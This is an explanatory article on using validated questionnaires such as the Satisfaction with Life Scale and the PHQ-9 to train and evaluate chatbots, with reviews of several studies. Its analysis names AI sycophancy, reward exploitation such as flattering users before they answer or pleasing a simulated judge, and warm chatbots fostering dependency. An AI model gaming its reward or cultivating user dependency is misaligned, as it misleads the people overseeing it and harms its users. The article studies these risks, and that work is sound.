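# Validated psychological questionnaires as rewards and tests for language models

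## What is a validated questionnaire, and what does validation show?

A psychological questionnaire is a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for turning the answers into a score. Psychologists use questionnaires to study qualities that can't be observed directly, such as loneliness and depression. They call a questionnaire validated once they have collected evidence that its score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Now that many people talk to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, some researchers use these questionnaires to judge how a chatbot affects its users. Others propose training models on the scores, so that the models learn to talk in ways that lead users to report better lives. Whether a score would still mean the same thing after a model was trained on it depends on what the score meant originally and how psychologists established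 that.

### Two instruments

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, is a short questionnaire with five statements, or items. Two of them are "I am satisfied with my life" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Respondents mark each item on a response scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their marks add up to a total score between 5 and 35. TBIMS's *Satisfaction With Life Scale*, a reference page for researchers on brain injury, lists 20 to 24 as average and 30 or more as very high satisfaction.

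Psychologists call the quality a score is meant to measure the construct. Here it is a person's own overall judgment of their life. Diener explains in *Satisfaction with Life Scale* that respondents may weigh health, money and everything else however they choose. That makes the construct unusually hard to check from outside, because a rich and healthy person who scores 12 has not made a mistake.

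The PHQ-9, the depression module of the Patient Health Questionnaire, asks about the nine symptoms that the American psychiatric manual listed for major depression when the questionnaire was developed, such as poor sleep, poor appetite and thoughts of being better off dead. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and doctors use 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Higher totals mean more severe depression, so anyone rewarding a model for helping would have to reward falling scores.

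Three other self-report scales come up often in work on language models. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures feelings of isolation and lack of company. The Working Alliance Inventory measures the bond between a client and a therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of the therapy. The Big Five Inventory measures five broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

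### How psychologists validate a scale

Validation usually starts with reliability, which is how consistently a scale gives the same score when the construct it measures has not changed. Classical test theory writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the test and E is random error. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X.

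Reliability can be estimated from a single sitting. If the items all reflect the same thing, people who score high on one should score high on the others, and Cronbach's alpha measures this internal consistency. For k items of equal variance with an average correlation r between pairs, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). *Self-Construal as a Mediator Between Identity Structure and Subjective Well-Being* reports an original alpha of 0.87 for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* reports 0.88 or 0.89 in four later waves of data. With five items, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.57. The PHQ-9 reached 0.89 in primary care, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.47 because it has nine items.

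The other estimate comes from asking people the same questions twice. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 at a clinic, and within 48 hours a mental health professional asked them the same questions by telephone. The two scores correlated at 0.84, with nearly identical means (5.08 and 5.03). The correlation should be lower over longer gaps, because people's lives change. For the Satisfaction with Life Scale, it was 0.54 over four years.

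Reliability does not reveal an error that shifts every score by the same amount, which matters a good deal here. T is a person's average score on the test, which may differ from their real level of the construct. If something leads every respondent to score three points too high, those points become part of T, the variances stay the same, and reliability does not drop.

Validation also examines factor structure, the pattern of correlations among the items. A scale that yields one total should have one main factor, an underlying dimension that accounts for most of what the items share. *Psychometric properties of the online Satisfaction with Life Scale in university students* found a single factor that explained 59% of the variance in answers. In Ghana, however, *Factorial validity of the Twi versions of five measures of mental health* found that a one-factor model of the scale fitted poorly,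 with a misfit index (RMSEA) of 0.138, where researchers usually want less than about 0.08. The index fell to an acceptable 0.069 when the model allowed the last two items, which both concern the respondent's past, to correlate beyond what the main factor explained. A chatbot that persuaded users to take a kinder view of their past might therefore raise only those two of the five answers, and the total would not show that the other three had stayed the same.

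Researchers also compare the scale with other measures. The developers of the PHQ-9 gave it to 6,000 patients in American clinics between 1997 and 1999, along with a general health survey. The strength of the correlation was 0.73 with the survey's mental health questions and 0.33 with its questions on bodily pain. Researchers hope for this pattern, in which more closely related constructs correlate more strongly. Still, each patient filled in both forms on the same day, and a person inclined to understate their problems will do so on both.

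Evidence from outside the questionnaire is harder to get but more valuable. A mental health professional who had not seen the PHQ-9 scores gave 580 of the patients a structured diagnostic interview. A score of 10 or more correctly identified 88% of those with major depression, and a lower score correctly ruled it out for 88% of those without it. But only 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had major depression in the interviewer's judgement. Most patients in a clinic don't have major depression, so even a low error rate among them produces many false positives. A high score is therefore a good reason to assess someone further, but it is not a sound basis for diagnosis by itself.

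The last check is measurement invariance, which holds when a scale relates to its construct in the same way across groups, times or conditions. In the usual model, a person's answer to an item equals τ + λη + error, where η is the person's level of the construct, λ is how strongly the item responds to it, and τ is the answer expected at a reference level of the construct. Researchers fit the model in two groups, force λ and then τ to be equal, and see how much worse it fits. They commonly accept invariance if the CFI, a fit index, falls by no more than 0.01. Al-Dossary reported invariance for the Arabic Satisfaction with Life Scale between men and women, across marital status, and between students and employees, according to *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Perceived Digital Well-Being Scale (PDWS)*. For a training reward, the scale must also be invariant between people who have spent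 weeks with a model trained to raise their score and people who have not. If conversation with the model shifts τ, equally satisfied people in the two groups will get different totals.

Most of the figures above describe differences between people at one moment. The developers of the PHQ-9 named this as the main limitation of their study and called for research that follows patients over time. A reward for making people better off relies on change within a person. The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom (2003) argued that models of differences between people don't justify causal claims about any one of them. For example, across a population, people who take more painkillers are in more pain, yet a given person who takes one usually ends up in less.

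### Rewards and evaluation signals

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model produces replies, a person or a program gives each reply or conversation a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make replies with higher rewards more likely. Over many rounds, this tends to raise the average reward. The reward is the only information about the world that the algorithm uses. If the reward is a user's life satisfaction score after a week of conversations, training strengthens whatever the model tended to do before high scores, which could be persuading the user to call an old friend or putting the user in a generous mood just before the questionnaire.

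An evaluation signal is used to assess a model, not to change its parameters. For example, a company might give the same scale to users of two versions of a chatbot and publish the average scores. The distinction between training and evaluation isn't perfectly sharp, since a company that always releases the higher-scoring version is also optimizing for the score, only with far fewer choices. In either role, the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want, and strong optimization tends to make a proxy a less reliable measure of what it stands for.

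### Does validity belong to the scale or to its use?

Psychologists do not agree on what "validated" establishes, so the word does not settle whether a scale is fit to serve as a reward. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, found no widespread professional consensus on its meaning.

The dominant modern view of validity comes mostly from Samuel Messick of Educational Testing Service. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he held that validity is a property of what scores mean, and of the actions people base on them, rather than of the test. Scores depend on the items, the respondents and the setting, so new evidence is needed when any of these changes. Messick described two general threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. The Satisfaction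 with Life Scale is open to the second threat because agreeing with any of its five items counts as satisfaction, so a habit of agreeing raises the total. Psychologists call any such influence on answers a response bias.

Messick also treated the consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but a bad outcome counts against validity only if it traces back to one of the two threats. For example, if a chatbot has learned to flatter users before they answer, and they report more satisfaction as a result, the scores are no longer a valid measure of satisfaction. But if users really are more satisfied and have also come to depend on the chatbot, the measurement may be sound, and the objection is to making satisfaction the goal.

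In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) turned this view into a procedure in which one writes out every inference that leads from the answers to the decision, then tests the doubtful ones. A doctor who screens patients with the PHQ-9 must assume that the answers reflect recent symptoms and that high scorers are more likely to be depressed. Someone who trains a model on the same scores must also assume that a fall in the score means a fall in depression, that the conversations caused it, and that both remain true after many rounds of training towards lower scores. Clinical screening does not require the last assumption, and the original validation data provide no evidence about it. On the Messick and Kane view, then, a scale that psychologists have validated for describing people is not yet validated as a reward, and whoever proposes the new use must supply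 the evidence.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected most of this approach. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They considered correlations with other measures irrelevant to validity and wanted researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the answer. On this view, using a valid test for a new purpose does not by itself make it invalid. For example, a thermometer in a patient's mouth still responds to body temperature just after the patient drinks hot tea, even though the tea also affects the reading.

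Borsboom's definition requires a causal path from the construct to the score, but it allows other paths too. A model in training can raise a user's life satisfaction score by improving the user's life or by influencing the answer directly. The scale may remain valid in Borsboom's sense even if most of the gain comes from direct influence. It stops measuring anything only when users would give the same answer however they felt. Validity in this sense is easier to establish but guarantees less, so it supports using such scales as rewards less than it first seems to.

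Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, proposed treating support for the meaning of a score and support for its use as separate questions, rather than using the word "validity" for both. This seems sensible for rewards. In practice, both camps would want much the same experiment, one that checks whether scores still follow the construct among people who have used the trained model. Borsboom insists on also looking at how those people arrived at their answers. Without that, a researcher could easily take agreement between two questionnaires as confirmation when both have the same bias.

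### Who fills in the form

A report that a model "improved PHQ-9 scores" can refer to quite different measurements, depending on who answered the questionnaire. When the user answers, the existing validation evidence at least concerns the same kind of respondent, a person describing their own life.

Developers can also put the questions to a simulated user, a language model playing a person. This is quick and cheap, which helps when training needs a very large number of conversations. But a simulated user that reports sleeping badly for two weeks has not actually done so, so it is doubtful that its score meets Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist. At most, the score predicts how a real person in that situation would have answered, and only data from real people can show whether the prediction is accurate.

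In other studies, the model answers the questionnaire about itself, so the score describes the model rather than the people it talks to. Some items then no longer make literal sense, since a language model has no appetite to report on. Others, such as personality items, could in principle predict how the model behaves. Researchers validated the scales on humans, so whether a model's answers mean anything has to be tested separately.

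Finally, the score may come from an outside rater: a clinician, a relative, or another model that reads the conversation. In the PHQ-9 study, the outside raters were interviewers, and the developers used their judgement as the standard for checking the patients' own answers. Outside ratings need validating too. Messick applied the same principles to ratings and observations as to tests. A rater who sees only a transcript may respond to how warm and fluent the model sounds, and doesn't know how the user's week went afterwards.

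## How would questionnaire scores train a language model, and has it been tried?

Companies already train chatbots on people's judgements, usually of single replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two candidate replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. This works well when someone asks for code, since they soon see whether it runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that it works badly when people ask about relationships or hard decisions, because the reply they prefer at the time may not be the one that helps them in the long term.

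One example from Anderson and colleagues is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" is kind and may well be accurate. But repeating it for weeks can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, and a rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to mark it down. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect ordinary preference training to produce sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement or flattery. They also cite research in which people readily took personal advice from a chatbot and were no better off for it.

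### What the proposers want

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. Developers would judge the model by delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. They would measure these by sending follow-up questions days or weeks later to users who had agreed to receive them. They would use the answers first to evaluate the model and then, "where validated", to train it.

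The proposal is more cautious than training on life satisfaction would be. It suggests using the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, a questionnaire on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, to evaluate a study as a whole. It also keeps truthfulness, helpfulness and the user's agency as separate training targets, with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation. But its condition "where validated" is demanding, and the original studies of these scales do not meet it under Kane's account of validity.

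The Human Potential Index is much broader, with 33 constructs that range from financial well-being and autonomy to gratitude, flow and peak experiences. Bigony released it in April 2022 with the cognitive psychologist Jeff Smith and the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, and *Empowering Tech Creators to Unlock Human Potential at Scale* describes it as a way for technology companies to measure what their products do for users. Bigony has since adapted it to language models by pairing each construct's self-report items with an observable signal in the model's behaviour. Developers could use the signals to grade the material that shapes a model's character, and then give users the questionnaires over a longer period to see whether those users were thriving.

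With this arrangement, training doesn't have to wait for users to answer anything. But it works only if models that show the behaviours used as signals also raise their users' autonomy or gratitude. Bigony knows of no test of whether a model trained this way improves its users' measured flourishing, under her framework or any other.

### From a conversation to a training signal

Suppose a company used the Satisfaction with Life Scale as a reward, and the user with the ambiguous romance agreed to take part. After talking with the chatbot on and off for a month, she fills in the five items and scores 22. By then she may have read several hundred replies, and that one score is the only feedback the training algorithm has on all of them. Anderson and colleagues recognize this as a credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions contributed to a late result.

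A crude solution gives every reply an equal share of the score, so that poor replies in a good month get as much credit as helpful ones. A better one learns a reward function r(s, a), where s is the conversation so far and a is the next reply. Researchers choose r so that its values over a conversation add up to roughly the final score R:

R ≈ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1)

They fit r by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides across many conversations. A type of reply that often precedes high scores then gets a high reward. But contented people may simply prompt that type of reply more often. If happy users like to talk about their holidays, for example, a model could be rewarded for discussing holidays even if doing so doesn't raise users' scores.

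Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, carried out these steps with real people's answers. They used 1,656 recorded video conversations between pairs of people, averaging 31 minutes, and the participants' answers to a survey question about how positive or negative they felt overall during the conversation. They split each answer into rewards for single utterances, using a program that reads facial expressions to give more of the reward to utterances that had pleased the listener. They trained Llama-2, an open language model, with the resulting reward function. In human evaluations, the trained model did better on qualities such as sensibleness and specificity.

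The reward function captured only part of what people had reported. The fitted function had a mean squared error of 176.9, about 28% lower than the 245.5 from guessing the average answer for every conversation. The reports also came from a single question about feelings, not a validated scale, and the people who answered it had been talking to each other rather than to a chatbot.

Memory may also skew the scores. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), paid workers rated a chatbot turn by turn and then rated the whole conversation. Their ratings of later turns tended to predict the final rating more strongly, possibly because they remembered those turns best. A reward function fitted to such final ratings will tend to give the closing replies too much credit. A questionnaire a month later should suffer less from this, but a job loss or a new friendship in the meantime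 can easily affect the score more than anything the chatbot wrote.

Waiting a month for every reward would also make training very slow. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest value models, which predict a conversation's eventual outcome, Φ, from its first part. Training can then reward each reply immediately with the change in Φ it causes. Over a conversation, these changes add up to the last value of Φ minus the first. If Φ is set to zero once the conversation is over, the sum is minus the first prediction, which the model did not influence. The extra rewards therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most in total. Researchers call this potential-based shaping.

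The guarantee holds only if the company still collects the real questionnaire score at the end and counts it in full. A company that finds the follow-ups too slow or expensive will be tempted to drop them and train on the predictions alone. The prediction is then a proxy for the questionnaire score, which is itself a proxy for how the user's life is going. If predictions correlate at 0.5 with scores, scores correlate at 0.7 with the construct, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, predictions correlate with the construct at only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. That figure applies to conversations from before training. The correlation could fall further during training, which favors replies with high predictions, including some that the predictor overrates.

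Prediction can work very well when the signal comes quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users would mark a reply with a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of a chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. But averages over many users hide mistakes about individual users. The paper also warns that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. Life satisfaction a month later is surely closer to those signals than to a Love reaction.

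The last step is reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Lee and colleagues maximized the average of the reward r minus γ times the KL divergence, which measures how differently the new and original models assign probabilities to text. A large γ leaves the model less room to exploit errors in r, but also less room to improve.

### How many people it takes

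To find out whether any of this had worked, the company would have to compare real users of the trained model with real users of the old one. Let d be the true difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

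Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in all. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, that effect is a difference of about two thirds of a point. An effect half that size would take 6,400 people per group. If only half of those invited return the follow-up, the company has to invite twice as many.

Asking people the same questions beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because the analysis can then account for differences that were already there. The required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. With ρ = 0.8, 576 people per group would be enough. The early questionnaire becomes a problem if it changes how people answer the later one.

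A company with millions of users could easily find 3,200 volunteers, but that is enough for only one comparison between two versions. Fifty comparisons during development would take 160,000 completed questionnaires without the saving. Training an algorithm on individual scores, one at a time, is harder still, because each score depends very little on which version the person used. When d is 0.1, the version explains about 0.25% of the variation in scores, and the rest comes from other differences between people and what happened to them that month.

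### Training on simulated users

Most of the training so far has used simulated users instead of questionnaire scores. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) trains a language model with a simulator that colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent had built for testing chatbots. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model that plays the user reasons about how this person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes the next message. A conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is its final emotion score divided by 100.

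Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios about problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people, and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its average score in the simulator's own test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

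These are large gains, but the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. A model that had learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 responds well to would score just as well as one that had learned to comfort people. Two other results suggest that the gains are partly specific to the training setting. In everyday chat, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, a gain of 24 points, compared with 66 in emotional support. With simulated users who kept more to themselves and accepted fewer of the model's attempts to help, the trained model scored 59.6, though such users are harder to please, so the score would have been somewhat lower in any case.

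The emotion score is also not a validated scale, although its developers did try to validate it. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score has a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how far a client feels understood and respected by a helper. However, DeepSeek-V3, not a client, rated how well 12 statements from the inventory fitted the private thoughts it had itself written for the simulated user. Those thoughts and the emotion scores come from the same chain of reasoning, so a high correlation shows that the simulator is consistent with itself, not that a person in the same conversation would have felt that way.

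Wang and colleagues sorted the model's replies by strategy and found that praise and what they call deep empathy became much more common with training, while advice stayed rare. Praise here includes praising the user's qualities and ideas, and deep empathy includes personal disclosures that agree with the user's view. They interpret the change as growth in real empathy, but it could as easily be growth in sycophancy, because the reward doesn't measure whether the agreement was warranted. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) builds on the design with a counselling system that earns one reward when the simulated client's emotion rises and a separate reward for moving the session forward.

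*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training on questionnaires. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who smoked or struggled with obesity. At each turn, Llama drafted several replies. In one version of the method, the researchers also simulated five further steps of conversation after each draft. GPT-3.5 then acted as evaluator and answered two questionnaires about every branch, one on satisfaction with the session and one on what the researchers call working alliance.

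Training uses the scores only to rank replies. The researchers averaged the items within each questionnaire and then averaged the two results. They paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one and kept the pair if the gap was at least 0.1. They then used Direct Preference Optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model, to make the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the other. Satisfaction has five items and half the total weight, so one extra point on a single item, such as "Did you learn anything?", raises the final score by 0.1 and could decide which reply the model learned to prefer.

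After seven rounds with the five-step look-ahead, the average score had risen from 3.45 to 3.98, about 0.7 of the original standard deviation. Satisfaction rose from 3.52 to 4.19 and alliance from 3.39 to 3.78, while conversations shortened from 43.7 turns to 34.4. GPT-3.5 played both the patients and the evaluator in the test, as it had in training.

The 17 items used to measure "working alliance" leave out agreement on goals and tasks, unlike the Working Alliance Inventory that the name suggests. Several items are about whether the therapist revealed its own thoughts and feelings, so a model could raise its score by talking about itself more. The therapist also scores higher on one item for taking charge of the conversation, which fits poorly with a method built on collaboration. Existing evidence for the inventory is therefore of little use in judging these scores, regardless of who answered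 the questions.

Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator might score the style of language models higher than good counselling, and that training could exploit this. They reply that any automated evaluator carries the same risk, whether or not the same model also plays the patient, and that human assessments had agreed moderately with the evaluator's. The first point is fair about training, but testing with a different evaluator would at least have shown whether the gains extended beyond GPT-3.5's scoring.

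Earlier systems based rewards on a questionnaire without having clients fill it in. *SupervisorBot* (2022) and *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer* (2024) both describe programs that suggest to a human therapist what to discuss next, and both base the reward on the Working Alliance Inventory. The later system scores each exchange by how similar its wording is to that of the inventory's items, so a therapist who said "we agree on our goals" would presumably score well whether or not the client agreed. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for counselling, notes that developers have seldom examined whether such models are valid or capture the long-term goals of therapy.

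### Do simulated respondents answer like real ones?

All of this matters more because simulated users don't fill in questionnaires as people do. *The Average Patient* (2026), the most thorough test of this so far, asked 17 language models to answer eight clinical questionnaires as patients of a stated severity, and compared their answers with data from real respondents, including 41,714 American adults who had taken the PHQ-9. The comparison used only answer sheets with the same total score, so any difference lay in which symptoms made up that score.

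Real people with the same total score can have quite different symptoms: one sleeps badly and has lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, they reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of cases, compared with roughly half of real respondents. They answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. The models seem to answer each item at the level typical of the named condition, which produces an average patient with some degree of every symptom.

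The researchers explain the sameness with a limit from information theory. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable something is. If Π is the description a model receives and X₁ to X_K are its answers, then

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(X_k | Π)

The left side is the total variety of answer sheets. The first term on the right is the information that the description carries into the answers, and the second is the randomness left in each single answer. A description that only names one of four severities carries at most two bits. The models' single answers were nearly fixed, with 0.29 to 0.73 bits of randomness each, against 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over the nine items of the PHQ-9, the models' figures allow about as much variety as an even choice among 6 to 97 answer sheets, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

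The total scores were also inaccurate. Patients described as mildly depressed had a median score of 12 and those described as moderately depressed had 17, both one severity band too high. The models may have read "mildly depressed" as a diagnosis, which usually goes with a score of at least 10. But when the researchers told two of the models only that daily life was mildly affected, nearly all the scores were still above the mild range.

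Pretence alone doesn't explain the pattern, because people who fake an illness evidently remember to leave some symptoms out. In another study, students who pretended to be injured in return for money answered "not at all" to questions about post-traumatic symptoms 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, that ratio was never above 0.37.

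Better prompts restore only some of the missing variety. Telling seven of the models that people with the same severity differ from one another raised their variety from 16% to 29% of the human level, and showing them five real answer sheets raised it to 48%. Giving the model a real person's symptoms and letting it supply only the words worked best. In simulated interviews, this restored between half and two thirds of the variety in the real profiles.

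A reward based on such patients would teach a chatbot to treat everyone with the same label alike. During training, the chatbot would rarely encounter someone whose only serious problem was sleep. The study also tested only how simulated patients answer from a description, so it doesn't show how their answers change after a helpful or harmful conversation, which is the change a reward depends on.

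In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), simulated users rated the conversations they had just had and gave their assistant the top mark for practical usefulness in 99.7% of cases. Human annotators who read the same conversations gave the top mark in 82.8%. If the simulated users' ratings were used as a reward, a model would learn very little from them because they are almost all the same.

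Simulated patients can also make training look more successful than it was. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated patients, with a clinical rubric as the reward, and then had psychiatrists play the patients. With the same automated rater, the gain from training was 0.34 when a language model played the patient and 0.21 when a psychiatrist did, so about 60% of the gain carried over to people. The psychiatrists also filled in a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, but they marked it as not applicable after 42% of conversations, and the few remaining pairs showed no clear difference.

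### Real self-reports in health coaching

Reinforcement learning has used real users' self-reports as rewards, but in programs that make much simpler choices than a language model does. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, draw on four such studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. In one, a program chose among five ways of encouraging people to do an activity that would prepare them to quit smoking, such as appealing to authority or helping them plan. The reward was the users' later rating, from 0 to 10, of how much effort they had put into the activity.

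The study collected 2,366 such samples, which was enough because the program had little to learn. The program described each user by three yes-or-no features, such as whether they felt like doing the activity, which gave eight types of situation. It chose among five actions, so each of the 40 combinations had about 59 ratings on average. A language model, by contrast, chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces at every step of a reply, in situations that never exactly repeat. The coaching studies show that self-reports can guide a small set of choices, but they give little reason to expect that a few thousand answers could shape free conversation. The effort rating was also a single question about something much narrower than life satisfaction.

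Albers and colleagues used the four studies to see whether language models could stand in for users when no real data exist. The models predicted how imaginary users would respond to each action. The researchers then trained a program on those predictions and tested it in a simulation built from the real data. The program beat simple baselines and did about as well as one trained on human raters' predictions, but both did worse than programs trained on what users had actually reported. This supports a modest use of simulated users, to narrow down the options before real people try them.

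### Cost, privacy and paternalism

Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term follow-ups are difficult and that the answers may be sparse and biased. They reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. They also describe methods that require fewer resources. Developers could score single responses for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The method that requires the most resources is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes, such as whether the user later regretted a decision. The comparison with engagement and retention is a good argument for measuring long-term outcomes, but it doesn't show that the measurements would be precise enough to train on. Developers would also have to check the scores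 for single responses against those outcomes.

A company could avoid the expense by changing the product instead of the training, for example by adding a coach mode based on written instructions. Anderson and colleagues think such features help but won't keep working on their own, because a model trained for approval keeps tending toward responses that win approval.

Training on questionnaire scores raises a privacy problem because someone has to link a questionnaire about a person's well-being to a record of their most personal conversations. The proposers say follow-ups should be opt-in, collect as little data as possible and protect privacy by design. But a company needs the conversations as well as the scores to work out which replies helped, which limits how far it can reduce the data it collects. People who volunteer for a well-being mode may also differ from those who don't, so a reward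 learned from the volunteers may suit the others badly.

Another worry is that a company would decide what a good life is and steer people towards it. Their proposed answer, Anderson and colleagues write, is to let users select the mode and the role. The model would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch it off. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to check what each mode is optimized for.

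The force of this objection depends a good deal on the questionnaire. A reward based on the Satisfaction with Life Scale imposes relatively little on respondents, because they decide for themselves what matters. An index that counts gratitude, passion and peak experiences sets much of that in advance, so a contented person who cares about none of these would get a low score, which the model would be trained to raise.

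## What have these scales shown when used to evaluate chatbots?

Training chatbots on questionnaire scores is still mostly a proposal, but researchers have already given validated scales to thousands of chatbot users to find out how the conversations affect them. The chatbots in these studies were not trained on the scales, so the results show how well the scales work before optimization can distort them.

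### Liked, followed and no better off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list, v, that pushes the activations towards replies with jokes, simulated emotions and personal disclosures. While Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, was writing, they changed its activations h to

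h + a·v

where a is the dose. At a = 1 the model was at its warmest, at a = 0 it wrote as usual, and at a = −1 it was cold and formal.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and, separately, to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. Participants talked with their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

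After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. They rated the warm versions (a above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.

Participants also reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, as a measure of how much they wanted the chatbot's company. By contrast, users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on this measure on average, and the difference widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In 23% of all participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

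The researchers checked these answers against behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. These participants had reported much more sadness about parting than those who didn't say goodbye (65.6 against 35.9). On average, though, the warm versions received no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Before and after the month, participants also filled in four validated scales: a four-item form on depression and anxiety drawn partly from the PHQ, an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, the WHO-5 on general well-being, and a six-item scale of social connectedness. Because the answers overlapped considerably, the researchers combined them into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05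 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

Engagement ratings peaked at about a = 0.5, so a company that chose among these versions by those ratings would pick a moderately warm one. The scales give no reason to think that this version helps its users. This mismatch is the best evidence so far that validated scales can detect something that users' ratings of a conversation miss.

But participants also rated how helpful the chatbot was, and the warm and cold versions differed by only 0.22 points out of 100. Asking that one simple question would therefore have raised much the same doubt. The well-being scales also did not detect the growing attachment, which appeared only when the researchers asked about parting from the chatbot and seeking AI company in future.

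Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found a similar gap between what people did and how they felt afterwards. In their study, 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions.

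The participants answered ten questionnaires on three occasions, covering depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood, work and social life, and the researchers combined the results into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, and everyone's scores were roughly back to their starting level. The advice changed what many people did, or at least what they said they had done, but it didn't leave them better off than talking about hobbies did. All nine groups talked with the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

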